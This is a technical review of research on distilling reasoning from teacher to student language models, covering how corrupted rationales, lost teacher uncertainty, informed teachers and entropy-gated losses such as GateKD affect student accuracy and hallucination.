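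The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was the same size as its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. The teacher's advantage was long reasoning, in which it checks results, abandons dead ends and tries other approaches. Li and colleagues collected 4,618 of the teacher's correct solutions to mathematics problems, made damaged versions of this training set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each version. They averaged the scores on four tests: MATH-500, OlympiadBench (675 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). The student averaged 54.2% before fine-tuning (the paper's table misstates this as 56.7%) and 66.3% after fine-tuning on the undamaged solutions.

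### Wrong content and wrong order

Corrupting the content of the rationales lowered the student's average score surprisingly little. When every rationale in the training set ended in a wrong answer, the student still averaged 63.1%, only 3.2 points less than with correct rationales. When Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits with random ones, producing statements like "1 + 1 = 3", it averaged 62.0%, a loss of 4.3 points. It averaged 63.0% when they removed every sentence containing words such as "wait" or "but". The average collapsed only when they corrupted all the digits, falling to 2.7%.

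To damage the structure, they had another model split the thinking part of each rationale into steps. They then deleted, shuffled or replaced some of the steps, taking the replacements from correct solutions to other problems. They left the final write-up after the thinking intact. The table gives the student's average score, in per cent, by the share of steps affected.

| Damage | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
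|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Damaging a third of the steps hurt the student's performance about as much as wrong answers did. When two-thirds were damaged, shuffling left the student with a gain of only 3 points, compared with 12 from undamaged rationales, and the other two kinds of damage left it slightly worse than with no training. A student trained on rationales made up entirely of replacement steps did 9.7 points worse than with no training, even though those steps all came from correct solutions.

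These students did copy the style of long reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much text as the untrained model and scored slightly lower. Li and colleagues conclude that a student mainly learns how steps follow from one another, including when to check and when to turn back, and that the content of each step matters much less. This is consistent with the harm that Jungseob Lee and colleagues found in rationales written with the answer in view. Those rationales all reached the correct answer, and the harm came from the instruction to argue towards a known answer.

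The exact losses are less certain than the contrast between training on wrong answers and training on shuffled steps. One AIME problem counts for 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points in the average. The student trained on wrong answers solved three fewer AIME problems than the one trained on correct rationales, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points it lost in the average. But the contrast also holds on the two larger tests, where wrong answers lowered scores by 0.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.4 on OlympiadBench, while shuffling all the steps lowered them by 7.4 and 9.4.

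Structure and content are also hard to separate. A shuffled step may use a result that hasn't been derived yet, which makes its content wrong or meaningless. The effect of structural damage also depends on the teacher. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the steps hurt an 8-billion-parameter student far more when the rationales came from gpt-oss-120b than when they came from DeepSeek-R1. Deleting 20% of DeepSeek-R1's steps even slightly improved the student's results on one hard test, presumably because many of the steps were redundant.

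Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones is milder than it sounds, because the original digit remains the most likely. If the replacements are random digits from 0 to 9, the original still appears with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, and each of the nine others with probability 0.07. A student that learns these proportions and picks the most likely digit still writes the right one, just as a majority vote removes a teacher's scattered errors. When every digit is random, each has probability 0.1 and the numbers carry no information, which would explain the sudden collapse. This calculation ignores the effect of scrambled digits earlier in the text. A teacher's systematic errors would not average out as random ones do.

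### The untrained student as a baseline

Li and colleagues reported the untrained student's score, which some other distillation studies leave out. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) show how much readers can miss without that score in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*.

Distillation may fail when the teacher is far more capable than the student, so a weaker teacher sometimes produces a better student. This is called the capacity gap. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions and do not always gain from the strongest teacher. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that small models quickly adopt the surface features of long reasoning, and proposes that their longer outputs then accumulate more errors. Some outputs never reach an answer. *Marco-o1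 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that mechanically copied a large model's reasoning patterns and got stuck repeating or second-guessing themselves. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused more than 60% of the failures of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long DeepSeek-R1 rationales.

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated a published experiment on the capacity gap and added a missing baseline, the students' scores before distillation. Their students had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained on about 5,000 correct rationales for problems from the MATH dataset. One of the teachers was QwQ-32B-Preview, which Li and colleagues had also used. On five mathematics tests, most students scored lower after distillation than before it. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote skills the students had learned in pretraining. If so,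 the original comparison mostly showed which teacher lowered the students' scores less.

Mixing rationales from two teachers, a remedy from the earlier work, turned out to be misleading for the same reason. It had seemed to close the capacity gap, but the mixed runs used larger batches and so updated the student only a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the same batch size in every run, the large teacher's rationales alone did as well as the mixture or better. The mixture had looked good mainly because it changed the student less. If training on the teacher's signal makes the student worse, a gate that drops part of that signal could look good for the same reason.

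Distillation did help with tasks that the students could not yet do. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, where the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 points higher than the students'. Most students improved. On a task that requires tracking seven shuffled objects, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 16% to at least 93% with each of four teachers.

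The capacity gap was less consistent. It appeared in eight of the eleven tasks on which distillation worked reliably when the teachers differed in size, but in two of ten when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better at every size, largely because it supplied more correct examples. In a task about closing brackets, the two teachers' students differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 0.25 points once both groups trained on the same questions. These results come from single training runs, with about 100 test questions per task.

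### What the student already knew

Li and colleagues' student could probably already do much of the mathematics before training, though not reliably. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning on correct rationales raised its score about as much as giving the model before fine-tuning 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and counting the best one. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts at each, and it gained very little from the same fine-tuning. A false product in the training text is more likely to harm a student that is still learning to multiply than one that already can.

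Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested this more directly. They trained models on long rationales for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The rationales are full of checking and backtracking but contain no mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 87.6%, close to the 90.1% it reached with rationales for real mathematics problems. On the harder AIME 2024, its score rose from 12.0% to 26.0%, well short of the 47.7% it reached with real mathematics.

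InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with less mathematical knowledge, started at 53.7% on MATH-500. Training on the game left it at 54.5%, while training on real mathematics raised it to 80.3%. The two models differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the form of reasoning helps mainly when a student already has the knowledge to use it. After training on solutions that Ren and colleagues describe as low-quality, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell to 72.5% on MATH-500 and from 29.1% to 7.9% on a programming test.

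### Smaller students

Li and colleagues ran all of their damage tests on the 32-billion-parameter student. Two later studies trained much smaller students on rationales with wrong answers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma-2-27B. The first two rows of the table come from *Learning from Mistakes* and the others from *Shape of Thought*. Scores are percentages, and those in brackets are for untrained models that saw four worked examples in the prompt.

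| Student and test | Untrained | Correct rationales | Wrong-answer rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, four mathematics tests | 32.2 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics tests | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 12 (17) | 23 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0 (9) | 34 | 18 |

The Qwen students in the first two rows learned almost as much mathematics from wrong rationales as from correct ones. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, students trained on wrong rationales did much better. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 66.2% after training on wrong rationales, 51.4% after training on correct ones, and 44.5% without training. Xueyun Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of wrong rationales, which they say makes a student less likely to learn narrow shortcuts.

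It isn't clear how wrong those rationales were, though. When the researchers had another model classify the errors in 3,660 of them, it put 2,599 under "evaluation system" and only 222 under calculation or logic. If "evaluation system" refers to problems with marking the answers, much of the reasoning may have been sound. Their second training set, from the multiple-choice test MMLU, contained more obvious mistakes, with 4,116 logical errors among 8,697 wrong rationales. Training on these did lower scores in the subject the students had trained on. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 45.8% instead of 53.2%, though the untrained model had scored only 26.6%.

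Chandra and colleagues found clearer harm from wrong rationales. In Countdown, where one wrong operation ruins the result, all three of their student models scored about twice as high when trained on correct rationales as on wrong ones. On MATH-500, wrong rationales did beat solutions written by people, but the human solutions were a weak standard. The Gemma student scored 17% after training on them, the same as the untrained model scored with four examples in its prompt. Training on wrong rationales improved on that by only about two points.

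In the same study, Chandra and colleagues also had the teacher write thoroughly flawed rationales, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones in varying proportions. As the flawed share rose from none to a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all, the 2-billion-parameter student's best score on MATH-500 fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The student trained only on flawed rationales therefore did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12%. These results show that the content of rationales does affect a small student's performance when enough of it is wrong.

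Ordinary rationales with wrong answers do less harm because much of their reasoning is right. Chandra and colleagues read ten such rationales from the Gemma teacher and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten rationales with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The samples are tiny, but they suggest Li and colleagues' set of wrong answers may also have contained a good deal of correct mathematics.

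Results also conflict among studies that select rationales for quality. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, improved small students by an average of 4.6% on seven datasets while using fewer rationales. They also selected for diversity and difficulty, so we can't credit the gain to accuracy alone. In Guha and colleagues' mathematics experiments, selecting answers at random worked better than every filter.

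Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, removed prior knowledge by training 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, with rationales from a program instead of a teacher model. Scrambling the words and symbols in the first tenth of each rationale's sentences made no real difference, even on problems longer than any in training. With three-tenths of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on problems of the longest length seen in training was 75%, compared with 99% with intact rationales and 25% without rationales. Even a model with no prior knowledge can therefore tolerate some damage to the structure of its rationales.

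Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems that were each paired with a rationale from a different problem. The model answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, while a model trained on answers alone got 88%. The mismatched rationales had made the model slightly worse, so its 82% score doesn't show that the content of rationales hardly matters.

### False steps before correct answers

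Most of these scores count only final answers, so a student could write many false statements without losing a point. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, scored the steps separately. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, answered questions about a supplied text. Each rationale had one step that named the type of question and another that quoted the relevant fact. In the damaged version, both steps were wrong but the final answer was always right.

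The Llama student trained on false steps was asked where a man was working while he also worked for Haigazian University. It named the wrong type of question, cited a job at an air force college from several years earlier, and then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. On the dataset containing this question, which tests reasoning about time, the Qwen student answered 63.9% of questions correctly after training on false steps and 52.9% after training on true ones. But it identified the type of question correctly only 20.4% of the time after training on false steps, compared with 47.1% after training on true ones.

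Training on wrong steps did not always improve the answers. On questions from a search engine, the Qwen student scored 20.3% with false steps and 26.3% with true ones. On a set of simple logic stories, the Llama student scored 86.2% with false steps and 94.4% with true ones. Training on answers alone did better than either kind of rationale on the stories, and better than true steps on the questions about time. These rationales were short and followed a fixed template, so a student could easily learn to write them without using them to reach the answer. This would be harder in a long calculation, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

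Training a model only on valid rationales doesn't guarantee that its steps will be valid. Puduppully and colleagues checked the rationales of a model they had trained this way. On problems of familiar length, almost all its correct answers came with valid steps, but on the longest test problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with faulty ones. About half of these faulty rationales contained no arithmetic or formatting error, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing each step with the problem.

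Factual questions are riskier, because one false statement may be the answer and no later calculation will expose it. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models trained on long reasoning, including students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave more false answers than ordinary chat models on three tests of truthfulness. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that distillation alone increased hallucination on factual questions, and linked such increases to a mismatch between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy. Neither study damaged the teacher's rationales on purpose, so neither shows how many of the false answers came from the teacher.

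## How a teacher's doubt becomes a student's certainty

A student can become more confident than its teacher without becoming more accurate, because its training data often leaves out how sure the teacher was. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, traced this loss of information in models from linear regression to small language models. They distinguish inter-student variation, the disagreement among separately trained students of one teacher, from intra-student variation, the spread of answers one student gives to the same question. Ideally, all the students would agree and each would be as unsure as the teacher. They argue that under the usual method, the students still disagree and each is too sure of its answers.

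### One sampled answer per question

Suppose a teacher answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The usual pipeline samples one answer and trains the student on it. If the student can memorise the question, its loss is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of 1. If many students are trained this way, each on its own sample, about 60% become certain of A and the rest become certain of B. The teacher's entropy was 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options, but every student's entropy is zero.

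If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the teacher's answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A student that trains on $k$ sampled answers learns the share of A among them. The variance within each student's answers averages $0.24\,(1 - 1/k)$, and the variance between students is $0.24/k$.

| Teacher answers per question | Variance within a student | Variance between students | Students that prefer B |
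|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.192 | 0.048 | 32% |
| Soft label (exact probabilities) | 0.24 | 0 | 0% |

The total is always 0.24. Sampling removes the doubt from each student and turns it into differences between students, which a developer who trains only one student can't see. If that student learns a hundred such questions and A is always right, it will be certain but wrong on about forty. If it later serves as a teacher, as Mentor-KD's mentor did, an entropy gate will pass all of those errors.

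The example assumes that the student memorises each question separately. When many questions are similar and the student can't memorise them all, it sees A in about 60% of similar cases and learns that proportion instead. The chess models that outplayed their human sources relied on this averaging. Single-sample training should therefore lose the most of the teacher's doubt on isolated facts and on small datasets that the student sees many times.

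### Tests of the effect

Cui and Pei's teacher model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. The ten students were copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, with the same starting weights. The teacher wrote one response per question, at temperatures that ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 across runs to vary its entropy. Cui and Pei drew 1,000 responses from each model, converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and found that the students' distributions were narrower than the teacher's.

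They also compared how much teacher and student varied on each question. Differences in the teacher's variability accounted for 9.5% of the differences in the student's when the teacher's temperature was 0.5, and 5.6% when it was 2.0. The student's variability was therefore a poor indicator of which questions the teacher had been unsure about.

Two other results fit the account less well. In the worked example, students disagree more as the teacher becomes less certain, but disagreement among the DistilGPT2 students stayed flat as the temperature rose. This may be partly because the measure records how much the students differ in their similarity to the teacher, and two students can be equally similar to the teacher while giving different answers. In another experiment, twenty students trained on identical teacher outputs varied slightly more than the teacher did. Cui and Pei reply that their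 proof doesn't cover fixed outputs. But each student in the main experiment also saw only one output per question, so this doesn't explain why the spread narrowed only in the main experiment.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from one of the simple classifiers that Cui and Pei trained on their teachers' top choices. It predicts forest type from map data. The student was about as accurate as its teacher (71.69% against 71.75%) but showed much less doubt, with average entropy falling from 0.800 to 0.408. On wrong predictions alone, it fell from 0.881 to 0.489. Cui and Pei call the difference insignificant because the two ranges of one standard deviation overlap, but those ranges describe how much individual test cases differ. With 10,000 test cases, an average can't halve by chance. On several smaller datasets, entropy barely changed.

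### More samples

The obvious correction is to sample the teacher more than once. For linear regression, Cui and Pei's results give the student's expected squared error with $k$ averaged responses as

$$E = B + \frac{c\,\sigma_T^2}{k} + \sigma_\eta^2$$

where $B$ is the squared gap between the teacher's average prediction and the truth, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the teacher's responses, $c$ depends on the data, and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is noise in the test labels. Extra samples shrink only the term that contains $k$. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is part of $B$ and stays there.

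Their other correction, variance-weighting, blends the teacher's estimate with the student's own and gives the teacher a weight of

$$w_T = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the student's responses. This works like a soft gate and has the same weakness, since a teacher that always gives the same wrong answer has zero variance and receives all the weight.

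The table shows the effect on the language models. Excess variability, which Cui and Pei call systematic noise, is how much more a distilled student's responses vary than those of the same model trained directly on the experts' answers. The last column shows the share of the student's variability that the teacher's variability accounts for.

| Training | Similarity to experts' answers | Excess variability | Variability shared with teacher |
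|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.319 | 0.173 | 7.1% |
| Five responses | 0.353 | 0.152 | 13.8% |
| Five, averaging | 0.365 | 0.136 | 14.4% |
| Five, variance-weighting | 0.365 | 0.139 | 15.2% |

Averaging five responses cut the excess variability by about a fifth. The gain in matching the teacher's doubt is less impressive, because the model trained directly on the experts' answers, without a teacher, scored 15.1% in the last column. Disagreement among students didn't fall, as its variance was 0.015 with one response and 0.017 with five. Cui and Pei describe the greater similarity to the experts' answers as a reduction in hallucination. But they did not count false statements, and a sentence that says a drug works can have a very similar vector to one that says it doesn't.

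### Soft labels and hallucination

Soft labels can transmit the 60/40 split without repeated sampling. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether soft labels also make students hallucinate less. They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a general instruction-response dataset, using either hard labels alone or hard labels plus a larger teacher's soft labels. The students then summarised news articles from two other datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum.

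One classifier checked whether the article supported each summary (consistency). Another used the model's attention to the article to estimate how much of the summary was factual (factual rate). The table gives both scores in per cent, first with hard labels and then with the heaviest soft-label weight that Nguyen and colleagues report for each student.

| Student (teacher) | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSum | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSum |
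|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (13B) | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (70B) | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (32B) | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Consistency improved in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but the factual rate fell in three of them. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs with different training settings. With less weight on the soft labels, Llama-3.1's consistency barely changed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels, because only the distilled students learned from a larger model, and the Llama-2 student also trained on text generated by its teacher.

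Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an article about a rugby player joining Sale Sharks. The student trained on hard labels ignored the news and wrote a history of the club, with details that weren't in the article. The distilled student summarised the article closely. But it also wrote that the player had signed a two-year contract, though the article doesn't mention its length. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but it is a hallucination by their own definition.

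They also evaluated four smaller students, with 350 million to 1 billion parameters. After distillation from Llama-2 7B, three of them gave answers closer to the reference answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while OPT-350M moved further away. These scores measure overlap in wording or meaning, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers are true.

Soft labels and sampled hard labels both pass on a teacher's confident errors. If the teacher gives a wrong answer 97% probability, the student learns it almost equally well from either. Soft labels help most when the teacher is unsure. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a student may inherit its teacher's hallucinations.

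The teacher's useful doubt also tends to be spread among only a few candidate tokens. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, measured how Qwen3-4B distributed its probability over a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens on reasoning text. At 93.4% of positions, the top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on roughly those 15 tokens scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, and one trained on the full distribution scored 47.4%. Both did worse than the same model before distillation. The student trained on 15 tokens matched the teacher's full distribution less closely, but the student always wrote its most likely token during the test, so its confidence can drift from the teacher's without changing the score.

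### A teacher that has seen the solution

In the cases so far, the training method loses some of the teacher's doubts, but a teacher that has seen the solution has few doubts to begin with. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied students that learn from a copy of themselves with the correct solution in its prompt. They measured expressed doubt by counting occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe".

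They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. It used an average of 182.5 of these words per solution without help, and 8.8 with a full worked solution in the prompt. Shorter solutions explain only part of the drop. Average length fell from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, but the rate also fell, from 14.0 to 4.7 such words per thousand tokens. When the prompt contained only the final write-up of the solution, without the long reasoning behind it, the model still used 159.8 of these words per solution.

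Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions of each kind. Training on unaided solutions lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 90.9% on MATH-500. Training on solutions written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2% and 65.5%, respectively. Jungseob Lee and colleagues found similar damage from rationales written with the answer in view.

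Switching to on-policy training on about 14,000 problems did not prevent the damage. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 12.1% for Qwen3-8B, 40.7% for the DeepSeek model and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest student lost the most, but size can't be the only cause, because the DeepSeek model has 7 billion parameters and lost far more than Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

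The loss pushed hardest against words that express doubt. The average gap between student and informed teacher was 0.076 per token, but it was at least 0.146 for every form of these words that Kim and colleagues measured, and 0.516 for one form of "Hmm". The DeepSeek model's predictive entropy also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248, so its predictions became more certain, as did its wording.

One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. After self-distillation, the DeepSeek model derived that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and that each column's two digits must add up to 9, but it applied only the second constraint, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept rechecking its constraints and reached the correct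 answer, 45.

To test whether the missing words caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during reinforcement learning. Solutions became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This suggests that the words matter, but a penalty on "check" or "actually" may disrupt a calculation in other ways. Asking the informed teacher to express more uncertainty raised its count of such words only to 31.4 and didn't prevent the decline.

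The harm also depended on how varied the problems were. Earlier work had found that self-distillation improved accuracy in chemistry while shortening the answers, but its dataset had only six main types of problem. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its score on those problems and made its solutions up to eight times shorter. Its performance on unfamiliar problems fell, and it fell most with the fewest training problems. Hesitation seems to be useful mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

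An entropy gate would probably not help here, because the informed teacher is confident and its solutions are nearly always correct. With an uninformed teacher, a gate could cause similar harm. When the DeepSeek model worked without help, its entropy at words of doubt was about 3.5 times its average, so a strict gate would remove many of those words from the training signal. Some later gates keep a minimum weight on every token for this reason.

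### When the teacher's doubt gets in the way

Preserving a teacher's doubt does not always help the student. If the training text contains the right answer, an unsure teacher weakens that signal by assigning some probability to other answers. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning when a model continues next-token training on a smaller, carefully chosen collection of text. They took OLMo-2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 60 billion, with or without soft labels from larger models.

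With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and equal weight on the text and the soft labels (using forward KL), the student averaged 36.1% on reasoning tests, compared with 26.1% without a teacher. On factual recall, it scored 29.0%, compared with 30.3% without a teacher. This loss is small, but every version of standard distillation that He and colleagues tried in mid-training reduced factual recall. When they distilled a student from scratch, moderate use of forward KL tended to improve both reasoning and recall.

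He and colleagues start their explanation with the facts the student still has to learn. They sorted facts into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. After pretraining without a teacher, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% of those in the highest. Most of the remaining facts were therefore ones the teacher was unsure of too.

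Suppose teacher and student both give the right word a probability of 5%. Ordinary training pushes that word's logit up with a strength of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The soft label adds no push because the two probabilities already match, so a combined loss that weights both terms equally gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.475. He and colleagues measured about the same ratio for the highest-entropy facts, with distillation pushing the student towards the right word about half as hard as ordinary training did.

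Their remedy, Switch Distillation, is a hard entropy gate. The student learns from the teacher, using reverse KL, on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and from the text alone on the rest. Reasoning rose to 44.7%, and recall was 29.3%. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the student was still well ahead on reasoning (50.6% to 38.5%) and slightly ahead on recall (28.2% to 27.5%).

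Entropy accounts for only part of that success. When He and colleagues chose the 20% of tokens at random, reasoning scores were 6.5 points lower but kept about two-thirds of the improvement over training without a teacher. When they kept the entropy gate but replaced the soft labels with the teacher's top choice, reasoning scores fell by 6.4 points and recall rose by 1.3. This second test is a cleaner comparison of soft and hard labels than the one on news summaries, because the teacher and the selected tokens stayed the same.

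The gate also had an unusually good fallback, because wherever it blocked the teacher, the student could learn from the actual next token instead. Within every type of text, the teacher's top choice matched that token less often as the teacher's entropy rose. When a student trains on rationales its teacher wrote, falling back on the text offers no such protection, because the text contains the teacher's own mistakes.

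## GateKD: weighting every teacher signal by its entropy

A student that trains on its teacher's rationales lacks the fallback that helped Switch Distillation. *GateKD* (Sermsri and Panboonyuen, May 2026) tries to protect such a student by using the teacher's predictive entropy to gate all three training signals. Sermsri and Panboonyuen argue that students pick up hallucinations because distillation is open-loop and treats all teacher outputs as equally reliable. The students are T5 and Flan-T5 models, the smallest with 80 million parameters, so the results apply directly to small students.

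### Three signals under one gate

GateKD's soft-label loss is the usual cross-entropy multiplied by a confidence $C(x)$:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\,C(x) \sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's and $x$ is the input.

The other two signals come from inside the teacher. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and recalculates that list layer by layer. GateKD penalises the distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states, $\|h^S - \phi(h^T)\|^2$, where $\phi$ converts the teacher's states into a form comparable with the student's. It adds a similar penalty, $\|A^S - A^T\|^2$, for differences in attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. Sermsri and Panboonyuen say both penalties are active only where the teacher is reliable. But the formulas for them on the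 project page contain no $C(x)$, so it isn't clear whether low confidence removes these penalties or only reduces them.

Because one measure controls all three signals, a confident error gets a high weight in all of them. If the teacher assigns high probability to Alice holding the red ball when Bob has it, the student copies the wrong probabilities along with the hidden states and attention that produced them.

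The project page and the authors' summary don't define $C(x)$, name the teacher or give the ablation figures. The definition matters because common formulas, like Sengupta and colleagues', barely lower the weight when the teacher is moderately unsure. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (Chen, Habibian and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models to answer questions about images, uses $\exp(-H/\log|V|)$. With T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a teacher split evenly between two tokens would get a weight of about 0.94. Even a teacher guessing at random over the whole vocabulary would get about 0.37, the lowest weight possible.

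The notation $C(x)$ also suggests one weight per question instead of one per token. If so, a single doubtful step would barely change the weight. Suppose that in a rationale of 100 tokens, 99 have an entropy of 0.1 and one, the digit the teacher was unsure about, has an entropy of 1. The average is 0.109, compared with 0.1 if that digit had the same entropy as the rest.

Copying the teacher's attention requires access to its internals and, in practice, a tokenizer shared with the student. This rules out GPT-3.5 and suggests that the teacher is a larger model from the T5 family. If Sermsri and Panboonyuen fine-tuned it on the training questions, as Lee and colleagues did with their mentor, it may be confident about nearly all of them, including those where its reasoning is wrong. The gate would then down-weight few of its errors.

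### What the loop contains

With a frozen teacher, nothing the student learns or gets wrong would change GateKD's weights. The teacher gives the same entropy for the same text throughout training, so a developer could compute and store every weight in advance. Sermsri and Panboonyuen call GateKD a closed feedback loop because the teacher's confidence regulates training throughout, but in engineering a closed loop measures its own result and adjusts to it, as a thermostat does when it reads the temperature of the room it heats.

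The loop would be closed in the ordinary sense if the teacher scored text the student had just written, or if the gate compared the two models. Neither of the authors' pages describes such a step. GateKD does check the teacher's reliability, which plain distillation does not, but it relies on the teacher to check itself.

An earlier gate for machine translation does respond to the student. Lee, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation*, used the teacher mainly to detect overconfidence. A human translation supplies the correct token $y_t$ at every position, and the gate compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

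$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q(y_t) > p(y_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha_t$ is 1, the student counts as overconfident and trains only on the teacher's distribution. When it is 0, the student trains only on the human translation.

Suppose the student gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.7. The gate selects the teacher, and the push on the word's logit is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If the student's probability later drops to 0.6, the gate selects the human translation, and the push becomes 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. The student's probability therefore tends to settle near the teacher's. Early in training, the student is rarely overconfident and learns mostly from the human translations. Later, the gate selects the teacher for more tokens, reaching more than 60% of tokens on the smallest of three datasets.

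This works only if the teacher's probabilities are trustworthy. Dongkyu Lee and colleagues therefore require a calibrated teacher, meaning that when it gives words a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them are correct. One way to calibrate a model is to choose the softmax temperature that makes its probabilities best fit held-out data.

On German-to-English translation, the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 35.96 without a teacher to 38.27. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 12.98 to 1.43 percentage points. Teacher and student had the same small architecture, so the student wasn't copying a more capable model. With a teacher trained in the standard way, the student scored 37.79 BLEU without temperature adjustment and 38.57 at a temperature of 1.5. Most of the gain in translation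 quality therefore didn't depend on the adjustment, but the adjustment cut the student's calibration error from 5.87 to 1.87 points.

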